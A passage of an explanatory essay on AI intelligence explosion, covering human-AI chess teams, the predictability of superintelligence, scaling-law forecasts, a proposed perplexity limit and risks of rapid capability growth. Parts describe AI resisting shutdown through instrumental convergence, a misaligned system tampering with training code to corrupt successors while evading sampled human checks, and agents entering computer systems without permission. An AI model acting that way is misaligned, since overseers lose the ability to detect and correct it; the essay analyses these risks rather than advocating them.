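| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team managed by a chess program | Up to 0.50 |
| Team managed by a program trained to know the partners' strengths | 0.54 |
| Team whose manager could simulate the rest of the game | 0.80 |

Information about the partners mattered more to a manager's results than chess strength. At its strongest setting, the chess program would have scored 0.94 playing the games itself, but it did much worse as a manager, probably because it chose moves that only a stronger player could follow up.

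Shoresh and Loewenstein then made Leela stronger. When it was only somewhat better than Maia, the team could still beat Leela playing alone. When the gap was larger, neither realistic manager could get the team to do this, but the manager that could simulate the game still could. So Maia still sometimes had the better move, but the realistic managers could not tell when.

Ciancarini and Pareschi conclude that the way people add value changes as machines improve. In chess, people went from choosing moves to choosing and configuring programs. Even that role has shrunk. Marginal Revolution reports that a program now decides which chess program to follow. When the machine is much better than the person, a person who overrules it is more likely to make its choice worse than better.

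People can also learn new ideas from AI. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which researchers found chess ideas in the program AlphaZero that were absent from human games, and taught them to four leading grandmasters. The grandmasters then did better on test positions, though this did not make them better than AlphaZero.

### Will the next explosion be a partnership?

In their *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents to work together in changing groups. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean the appearance of a new kind of collective intelligence, not faster AI progress. They reject the idea of a single machine that improves itself until it far surpasses everyone else.

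Part of the argument is historical. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what no single member could do alone. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding how the system served the economy. Language models continue this sequence because they learn from what huge numbers of people have written.

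Their other evidence is their earlier finding that some reasoning models work through hard problems in a kind of internal debate, questioning and correcting themselves from different points of view. Encouraging this behaviour made the models more accurate. The models had developed it on their own when developers rewarded them only for correct answers.

This is a good reason to expect groups of agents to outperform a single agent, but it doesn't show that the groups need people. All the participants in those debates were parts of one AI model. The historical examples don't show it either, because only human minds were available to form a society. The essay has no measurements of teams that include people.

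People could soon be the slow part of such a society. If a company had 4,000 human researchers and ran 2 million AI researchers, the low end of Chan and colleagues' range, each person would have less than a minute per working day for each AI researcher. Chan and colleagues also warn that people who become less involved in AI research may lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems, and would then contribute less.

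Evans and colleagues suggest, as a partial answer, that people could direct AI agents through rules, audits and institutions without reading everything the agents produce. Courts work this way because judges, lawyers and juries have defined roles, and nobody has to supervise every participant's thoughts. A few people could then oversee a very large workforce, as the heads of big companies already do.

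But it would also reduce what people contribute to the work itself. If people must approve every important step, they limit its speed. If they only set goals and rules, the research can go much faster, but AI makes most of the discoveries. Evans and colleagues want people to stay involved mainly so that no single intelligence, human or artificial, regulates itself. That is an argument about how society should use AI, and a company racing its competitors may decide that the delay is too long.

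For now, AI research looks more like chess in 2005 than chess today. People are better at choosing goals and recognising important results, while AI is much faster at writing code and running experiments. Chess suggests that this stage can last long after machines become very good. In 2017, 20 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Edwards was still finding winning moves that programs had missed. The stage may be much shorter in AI research, where companies are training AI to take over the work that people still do best.

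### Are teams harder to forecast?

Human involvement makes the speed of progress easier to forecast, because the work people still have to do limits how fast research can go. But this limit changes with the human share of the work, which shrank quickly at Anthropic in 2026.

The results are harder to forecast. A person who uses something like Ashby's amplifier can say in advance what a good answer must do, but not what the answer will be, since otherwise they wouldn't need to search. Even simple effects of working with AI have surprised experts. In METR's first trial, experts expected AI to save programmers a lot of time, but the programmers slowed down. Results also vary widely between teams. In the 2026 meta-analysis, about 94 percent of the variation in synergy reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team.

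The letter is therefore right that people cannot list in advance what they will achieve with AI. But some outcomes are still more likely than others, and most measured gains have been moderate. The uncertainty also depends on people having something to add, because once they don't, predicting what a team will achieve is the same as predicting what the AI would achieve alone.

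## Can anyone predict what a greater intelligence would do?

People can sometimes predict what a more capable agent will achieve, but rarely how. A beginner playing chess against a world champion cannot predict the champion's next move, but can be almost certain of losing. People can also try to forecast the general level of capability at some date, such as how strong the best chess program will be next year. The best-known arguments for unpredictability are strong for particular acts, much weaker for results, and very weak for levels of capability.

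### The story Vinge could not write

Vinge ran into this problem when writing fiction. In 1966 he published a story about a chimpanzee with amplified intelligence, and he thought the important sequel would be about the first amplified human. When he tried to write something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, quotes Vinge's account of the rejection.

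Campbell had a point, because an author would have to come up with a superhuman mind's invention in order to describe it. But the author could still write that the amplified person became rich, without knowing the ideas that led to it. The difficulty is with particulars, which fiction needs more than forecasting does.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is like a human one but much faster, from a "strongly superhuman" mind, which differs in quality in ways he found hard to describe. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after experiencing a thousand years of a dog's life. If not, people could not work out a strongly superhuman mind's ideas just by thinking for longer. A weakly superhuman mind should be easier to anticipate, since people could reach the same conclusions with enough time.

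This is an analogy, not a proof, and Vinge did not treat the future after the Singularity as completely unpredictable. He expected minds after it to communicate at very high bandwidth, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. These forecasts could turn out to be true or false.

### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that human history is unpredictable even without superhuman minds. His target was "historicism", the belief that history follows laws from which we can read off its next stages, as Marx thought it did. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument, whose core is as follows:

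1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No one can predict, by scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So no one can predict the future course of history.

McDonough illustrates this with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know what people would later learn about growing food. Marx predicted a revolution but also failed to allow for new knowledge, some of which came from his own books. Capitalists could read them and change their practices to prevent the revolution.

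Popper found the second premise convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on Popper's book *The Poverty of Historicism*, gives the example of the internet. Anyone who knew in 1957 exactly how it would work would already have had that knowledge, so it would not have been a future discovery. Popper accepted that this is not a logical proof, but said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a "calculating machine", can predict its own future results.

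Popper's argument works against anyone who claims to know what a discovery will be before someone makes it. It doesn't rule out knowing that a discovery is likely, or roughly what it will do. An engineer can forecast that batteries will get cheaper without knowing which chemistry will make them so. Popper limited the conclusion to developments that depend on new knowledge, and he accepted predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will happen".

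A machine that cannot predict its own discoveries may still predict those of slower thinkers, just as a teacher can often tell what a pupil will work out next. Popper's proof, if it is sound, therefore implies that a superintelligence could not predict its own future discoveries, but it does not show that human science would be unpredictable to it.

Popper's argument comes closest of these to the sentence in the 2015 letter about what people might achieve with magnified intelligence, but it would have supported the same sentence in 1957. AI strengthens the argument only by producing new knowledge faster, which makes more of the next ten years depend on things nobody yet knows.

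### Would a perfect predictor have to be as intelligent?

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no one can accurately predict its decisions.

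The proof shows at most that no one can predict all of a greater intelligence's decisions, and it leaves open how many a person could predict. When a champion can checkmate in one move, a beginner may see the move too. Yampolskiy accepts this limit, defining unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently". Statistical forecasts can still do better than chance.

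The step from prediction to intelligence also assumes that the predictor has no help. Someone who ran an exact copy of the system on the same inputs would know its decisions without being as intelligent as the system. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety, includes this condition when it says that the designers of a superhuman chess program give up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". Running a copy is a useful way to predict a chess program, but it may be much less useful for a superintelligence, because the copy would need the same inputs as the original, including people's reactions to what the original does, and might be just as dangerous to run.

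The proof does not support Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. Nobody can say which move a strong chess program will make, but its programmers can be sure that the move will be legal. Similarly, safety requires only ruling out harmful acts, not predicting which of the remaining acts will occur. Whether anyone can rule out every harmful act by a superintelligence is a hard question that the proof doesn't settle.

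### What computability theory proves

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues prove that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm people. Their proof uses Alan Turing's result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

Take any program T that cannot affect the outside world, and write a new program with two instructions:

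1. Run T until it stops.
2. Do something that harms people.

The new program harms people if T stops and is harmless if T runs forever. We could therefore use a perfect harm-checker to find out whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can do this for every T, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

The proof is sound for a checker that must handle every possible program. To apply it to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program. A safety check on the superintelligence would then have to cover all of them.

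The theorem does not depend on intelligence. The two-instruction program is not intelligent, and the same proof applies to word processors. In an earlier version of the paper, also called *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca and colleagues note that people use smartphones every day without any proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may be right, but that doubt needs support from something other than the theorem.

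*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, points out that engineers need to check particular programs, not all programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. The response also questions whether being able to run any program makes a superintelligence unpredictable in principle. A person with pencil and paper could carry out the steps of any program, but people are not unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to work on for reasons. Developers could also design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, or build it from parts with proven properties.

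One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples later supported this reply. They compared checking for harm with finding "busy beavers", the simple programs of a given size that do the most before stopping. No general method can find them for every size, but people can still solve particular cases. In 2016, about 40 programs with five states (a measure of size) remained unclassified, and the record-holder ran for 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration classified them all and proved that no five-state program that eventually stops runs for longer than the record-holder.

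Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that checkers can make approximate judgements, with an error rate that in the best case would be arbitrarily small but never zero. That is a much milder conclusion than their title suggests. The 2024 paper *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* disputes their separate claim that a general theorem makes it impossible to decide whether a machine has a given non-trivial property, such as superintelligence.

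CSER does not conclude from this that AI will be easy to predict. AI programs may be so complex that nobody foresees what they will do, even though no theorem rules out predicting them. This practical difficulty is more serious than the theoretical one, because the theorem would hold even if every AI system people built were simple and harmless.

### Surer of the win than of the moves

Yudkowsky accepts that people cannot predict a superior agent's exact acts, but says they can still know something about it. He calls the resulting state of mind "Vingean uncertainty", in which we become less sure of an agent's next move and more sure of the outcome as the agent becomes more capable.

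Chess ratings make the second half of this precise. On the Elo scale, a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

| Rating advantage | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

Between equal players the result is wide open. With a gap of 800 points it is nearly settled, although the weaker player understands the stronger one's moves much less well. (An expected score of 0.91 is not quite a 91 percent chance of winning. It could also mean 82 wins and 18 draws in 100 games.)

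*Vingean uncertainty* distinguishes unpredictable moves from random ones by imagining an opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose you estimate how likely the chess computer Deep Blue is to make each legal move. If you have no idea, you might give each of 20 moves a 5 percent chance. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. Your predictions for each player's next move are identical, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. When a move looks bad to you, it is probably a blunder if RandomBlue made it, but if Deep Blue made it, you have probably overlooked something.

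People could forecast Deep Blue's victory only if they knew it was trying to win. Its programmers knew this because they had built it to compare positions by how likely they were to lead to a win. If they had mistakenly built it to lose, greater skill would have made its defeat more certain. Similarly, a forecast of what a superintelligence will bring about is only as good as our knowledge of its goals. Bostrom, in a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, suggests working out which values the superintelligence's creators are likely to have, because an agent with advanced technology could make the world conform to its values. This assumes that the creators can give it the values they intend.

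The ratings also summarise thousands of earlier games. We have no such record of contests between people and a superintelligence, and the real world has no fixed rules that determine which contests it would win. A champion with only a king left cannot checkmate anyone, no matter how large the rating gap. So to predict that a superintelligence would get its way, we need to know both that it is more capable and that its situation leaves it some way to succeed.

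Those limits can themselves be a basis for prediction. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, the research group AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disc. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has become as large as the disc. A superintelligence could not forecast the ball's path either, so we can confidently predict that it would fail at this task. (It might still win the game by controlling the ball with many small nudges.)

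The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, recommends using the laws of physics in this way to exclude some futures. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, similarly points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock over the board.

That confidence depends on knowing the ways a system can act. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky notes that people in the nineteenth century did not foresee molecular nanotechnology, and that we may not know all the laws of physics. An intelligent agent would look for unknown laws that help it and ignore the ones that don't, so our ignorance is more likely to make us underestimate it than overestimate it. But new physics can also reveal restrictions, such as the speed-of-light limit. Yudkowsky adds that if faster-than-light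 travel were possible, it would be harder to explain why no other civilisation has reached us. Nobody can list everything a superintelligence could do, but some capabilities are much less likely than others.

### Aims that serve almost any goal

Some aims may be foreseeable even when the final goal is not. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to own every stamp can both use money, and neither can succeed if they die tomorrow. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that the same applies to AI, and Bostrom later developed the idea. Whatever an AI system's final goal is, the system will usually be more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps its present goals, becomes more capable and acquires resources. This claim is called instrumental convergence.

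*Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of a giant alien machine. If we saw superconducting cables in it, we could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, even if we had no idea what the electricity was for.

A small model shows when the claim holds. Suppose that an AI can shut down, which leads to outcome A, or keep running and then choose between outcomes B, C and D. If we know nothing about its preferences, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a three in four chance that it will keep running. With 99 later outcomes instead of three, the chance rises to 99 in 100. But now suppose that chance, not the AI, decides between B, C and D. If the value the AI places on each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, it will prefer to shut down half the time. So in this model the bias towards running comes from having more choices later, not from survival as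 such.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a similar conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He used decision theory to ask what agents with randomly selected desires would tend to do. They were biased towards keeping their desires, leaving less to chance and taking options that gave them more choices later. He found no general bias towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that his results give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

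Developers also do not pick an AI's goals at random. They train it for particular behaviour, and we cannot work out which goals that training produces from a model based on random goals. Deep Blue was superhuman at chess but never tried to get more computers, because its program considered only chess moves. Instrumental convergence is a more plausible forecast for an AI that makes long-term plans in the wider world and has goals that more resources would always help it achieve. Even then it predicts only a tendency, so we might expect such a system to resist being switched off without having any idea how.

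### Forecasting the next model

AI developers regularly forecast the results of training before they pay for it. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its average error is higher the less probability it gave to the tokens that came next. The physicist Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that this error falls smoothly as developers use more compute, data and parameters. The error was roughly proportional to compute^(−0.05), so ten times as much compute reduced it by about 11 percent.

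People often express the error as perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average error)

A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. If its developers used ten times as much compute, the formula above would predict a perplexity of about 6.4.

OpenAI used this kind of regularity to predict GPT-4's performance before it finished training the model. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. But GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed the trend on a reasoning task where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones.

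In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities that were absent in small models but appeared in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps in ability came from the way researchers scored the tests.

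Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets no credit unless every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 50 percent of the time, it will almost never get the whole number right. At 80 percent per digit it gets 11 percent of the numbers right, at 90 percent it gets 35 percent, and at 99 percent it gets 90 percent. The model's score appears to jump even though its accuracy on single digits improves steadily.

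This explains many of the jumps, but it doesn't make them unimportant. A bank transfer with only one wrong digit is still wrong. The reply gives forecasters a method. They can find a measure that improves smoothly and then calculate what it implies for the result people care about.

Later work has had mixed success with this method. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared about 100 public models and found that a few underlying abilities accounted for most of the differences between them. They could predict some supposedly emergent abilities, and GPT-4's performance as an agent, from simpler tests. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models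 would master the task without it. In some cases this worked for models with up to four times as much compute, which is little more than a year's growth when compute is increasing about threefold a year.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, reviewed earlier data and found that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also alter the trend.

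Popper's distinction between laws and trends helps explain why some of these forecasts work better than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that a trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change, so it cannot support an unconditional prediction. A scaling law is a conditional prediction of a model's error if its developers use a certain amount of compute and data with a certain method. It does not predict whether they will do so.

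A curve of capability against time leaves such conditions implicit. Epoch AI extends the trend in its capability index to get what it calls a "naive forecast". Growth in the index sped up sharply in April 2024, so extending the earlier line would have predicted only about half of the gains that followed. The record of dated forecasts also includes large errors in both directions.

Even a correct forecast of an index may tell us little about what AI will be able to do. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, which supports Walsh's objection about the choice of scale. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by naming a task, such as running a research project for three months, and asking when AI will be able to do it. But scaling laws are least accurate at predicting performance on particular tasks.

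### A limit based on perplexity

One proposal for regulating AI depends on this difference between average error and particular abilities. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the limits would change over time, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI has also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

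Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because developers can forecast it better than any other quantity. A company could therefore estimate, before an expensive training run, whether the new model would cross a limit.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This trial-and-error training can make a model much better at programming or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Companies limited only on perplexity could therefore put their compute into reinforcement learning and keep making their models more capable without exceeding the limit.

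Perplexity is also an awkward measure of how far AI exceeds people. Redwood Research found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models, which were far less capable than people at almost everything else. AI surpassed people at this task on ordinary text years before it could do a week of a programmer's work. A company would therefore have to calibrate any limit based on perplexity against other tests to know what abilities it allowed.

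Kaplan's objections do not rule out using perplexity as one of several warning signs. A model with unexpectedly low perplexity would deserve closer testing. But if a model passes a perplexity limit, a regulator learns little about whether it can, say, design a virus or deceive its testers.

### Does the unpredictability claim undermine itself?

If no one could predict anything about a superintelligence, no one could predict that it would cause a disaster, cure diseases, make people rich or leave the world much as it is. People who say that superintelligence is completely unpredictable therefore contradict themselves if they also say that it will probably kill everyone, or if they conclude that it is nothing to worry about.

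This objection refutes the claim that nothing a greater intelligence would do can be predicted, but few defenders of unpredictability go that far. Vinge called human extinction one possibility, which is compatible with being unable to predict whether it will happen. Yampolskiy thinks people can make some predictions about the AI systems they design, and hopes to make those systems safer.

Complete ignorance about what a superintelligence would do does not make disaster as likely as not, so it cannot justify alarm on that ground. If we divide the future into disaster and no disaster and treat the two as equally likely, the chance of disaster is one half. It drops to one third if we divide the future into disaster, stagnation and abundance instead, though nothing about superintelligence has changed.

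A better argument is that an unpredictable agent is dangerous if it is also powerful. Yampolskiy suggests that there are infinitely many ways to reach any goal and that most of them are unsafe. A bomb-disposal team has similar reasons for caution when it doesn't know how a device works, but it does know that the device is a bomb. The argument about AI also relies on predictions. It assumes that the system will be able to change the world a great deal, and that most large changes not chosen with people in mind would be bad for them. The argument is therefore inconsistent with the claim that nothing is predictable.

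The moderate claim, that we can't foresee a superior agent's particular acts, does not contradict itself. It weakens safety plans that depend on guessing what the agent will do, because the agent may use a method the planners haven't thought of. It also weakens detailed promises about which diseases AI will cure and how. It has much less effect on forecasts based on a system's goals, resources and limits. Those forecasts may still be wrong, but critics have to show why, and can't dismiss them just because the agent is more intelligent than we are.

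## Why would a rapid rise in AI capability be dangerous?

A rapid rise in AI capability would be dangerous because much of what protects people from new technology, such as vaccine production, safety testing and lawmaking, would not speed up as much as the technology. People could also lose the ability to supervise AI research once they no longer do it themselves, and one company or country could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Good's argument does not show that any of this would happen. He only added the condition that people must be able to control the machine.

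### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project would have begun in October 1926, and the first bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

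Technology would develop ten times faster, but people would still think, talk and learn at their usual speed. If human thought sped up tenfold too, the same events would just happen sooner. To illustrate the difference, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology develops as it did over the century but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

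Many institutions also have fixed schedules. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. If technology advanced ten times as fast, 15 days would bring as much progress as five months do now, and a government elected for four years would face 40 years' worth of new technology. Governments can shorten some of these delays, but shortening a notice period gives outsiders less time to read the evidence and object.

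### Threats that speed up more than defences

Chan and colleagues worry most about areas where AI speeds up a threat more than the measures against it. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

Suppose that it takes a year to design a dangerous virus, a year to design a vaccine against it, and another year to produce and distribute the vaccine. Attackers can then create two viruses in the time it takes to protect people from one. If AI makes design ten times as fast, a vaccine reaches people after about 13 months instead of 24, which is a real improvement. But attackers can now design a new virus every five weeks, or 11 in those 13 months. (They would also need laboratory work, which AI might not speed up as much.)

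Computer security is less one-sided, because attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI. But human procedures can still slow defenders down. If a hospital tests every software update for two weeks before installing it, its computers remain vulnerable for those two weeks, however quickly AI wrote the update.

If capability rises quickly, a model that can help someone make a biological weapon might appear before its developers have adequate safeguards against misuse. Slower progress would give governments and companies more time to build the safeguards first, or to agree not to develop the ability at all.

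Rapid progress could also take away the chance to learn from small failures. In 2026, AI agents from several companies entered other organisations' computer systems without permission (Chan and colleagues; Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Developers could investigate these incidents before they had far more capable systems. Ord argues that larger jumps in capability from one model to the next would remove this opportunity, because the first serious failure might come from a system that could do much more damage.

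For example, if AI progress were ten times faster than today, a company that releases a model every three months would fit two and a half years of progress at today's pace into each release. It could keep each jump in capability at its present size by releasing models ten times as often, but it would then have only about nine days to study each one before the next. Ord mentions limits on monthly capability gains and compulsory pauses at set capability levels as possible remedies. Either would restore some of the time for study.

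### Research that people no longer do

People who build a system themselves have many chances to notice problems. If AI builds it instead, they lose those chances and may eventually lose the expertise to recognise a problem. Developers could ask other AI systems to check the work, but Chan and colleagues say that no one yet knows how to make such oversight reliable, and that recent models have become harder to oversee.

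A rapid rise in capability is most dangerous if an AI system is misaligned, meaning its goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. Ord points out that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Suppose AI makes 10,000 changes to a company's training code and data in a week, and people have time to check 100 of them at random. If the AI has tampered with one change, there is a 1 percent chance that anyone will check it, and even then they may not see what is wrong.

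A company can usually deal with a flaw in an ordinary product by withdrawing it. But if a flawed AI system has already built its successor, withdrawing the first system does not fix any flaw in the second, which may go on to build a third. The developers could start again from an older system they trust, but they would first have to know that something had gone wrong, and they would fall behind competitors.

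Nobody has shown that an AI system would try to pass its goals on to its successors, but some systems might have a motive to do so. An AI with long-term goals will usually be more likely to achieve them if its successors share them, which is an example of instrumental convergence. Automated research might produce well-behaved systems every time, but people might have little way to tell whether it had. Chan and colleagues think that a loss of control could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction.

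### Why METR thinks the present risk is low

In August 2026 Anthropic publicly rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's assessment, notes that Anthropic had previously rated this risk "very low". Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right.

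They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or how it trains its models to behave. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

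The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions.

Anthropic's own argument has a similar weak point. Its *Risk Report* (2026) considers it very unlikely that the company's models have severe misalignment that is both hidden and pervasive. If they did, however, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that the company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It also lists as a limitation that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

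The present low risk from AI is poor evidence about the risk from an intelligence explosion. If today's models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a rapid rise in capability would remove their main protection first. Their behaviour is already imperfect. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most caused no known real-world harm, perhaps partly because the models were not capable of causing more.

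### How a small lead could become decisive

A lead of a few months gives a developer a bigger advantage when progress is faster. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, as at the start of their 17-month example, a four-month lead makes a developer's software about 1.9 times as good as its rival's. At ten times that pace, the same lead makes it almost 500 times as good. The developer could then run almost 500 times as many AI researchers as its rival on the same number of chips, unless the rival found a way to copy its advances sooner.

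Power also depends on things like territory, factories and allies, so this would not make the leader 500 times as powerful. But in some fields a large enough advantage in research could settle a contest. Chan and colleagues give the example of a state that turns a modest lead in military research into a decisive one in cyberspace. It might find the flaws in its rivals' networks, and repair those in its own, before the rivals' systems could do either.

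The mere expectation of such an advantage could cause a conflict. A government that expects to be helpless against a rival in a year has a reason to threaten or attack that rival now, even if the intelligence explosion would never have happened.

Within a country, leaders usually need many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. A president who wants to ignore an election needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate. If AI did most of their work, their refusal would matter less, and a small group might be able to seize power or keep it. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the risk of human takeover. Making AI obedient does not remove this risk, because a machine that perfectly met Good's condition of docility would be ideal for such a group.

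Competition also makes it harder to slow down for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists criticisms of Anthropic, including that it dropped its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

### Reasons to expect less danger

Chan and colleagues also explain why the effects might be milder. If AI becomes superhuman in only a few fields at first, society will have more time to respond. A shortage of data might hold back the other fields even if progress in those few were very fast. But superhuman hacking would be dangerous by itself, and an AI that was superhuman at AI research might be good at finding ways around its other weaknesses.

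Even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much. Scientists would still have to run experiments, manufacturers would have to set up supplies of special materials, and both would have to follow regulations. *AI as Normal Technology* similarly expects AI to take decades to spread through the economy.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could get more out of old data, replace some experiments with simulations and design the remaining ones much better. They use the standard growth equation with λ at 0.75, in which making technology advance ten times as fast takes about 22 times as much research effort. If 30 percent of that effort is physical work and equipment that do not grow, the same speedup takes about 80 times as much intellectual work. They expect AI to supply far more than that, and conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if nobody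 agrees to slow down.

How much a larger workforce speeds up progress depends on how well researchers can divide up the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss this in a footnote that credits Trammell. In the model they consider there, each further increase in the workforce helps less than the last. Ten million times as many researchers then make progress only about 13 times as fast, even without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their case is no longer clear under this assumption.

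Of the reasons to expect less danger, physical delay is the most likely to still apply if AI capability rises very rapidly, because better software does not make cells grow faster or concrete set sooner. Robots might eventually shorten the delays, but building enough of them would take time. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, automated factories that build more automated factories double in number about every two and a half years. But physical delay protects people only from harms that need laboratories or factories. It would not stop an attack on computer networks or a loss of control inside a data centre, and it can hold back vaccines more than the viruses they are meant to protect against.

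AI could also speed up safety research. Anthropic's agents have already outperformed two human researchers on one safety problem with a clear score. Faster research would help a great deal if people could check the results as quickly as AI produced them. But if the AI doing the research might itself be misaligned, people have to decide whether to trust its findings, and that may take as long as it does now. Some preparations also cannot wait for AI's help. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion, because a side that is already far ahead has little reason to sign.

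Chan and colleagues say that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures years or decades sooner, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say it could also bring much longer healthy lives and material abundance. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so ending it five years earlier could save about 3 million lives. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rapid progress would bring problems that people should prepare for, not that it would be worse overall than slow progress.

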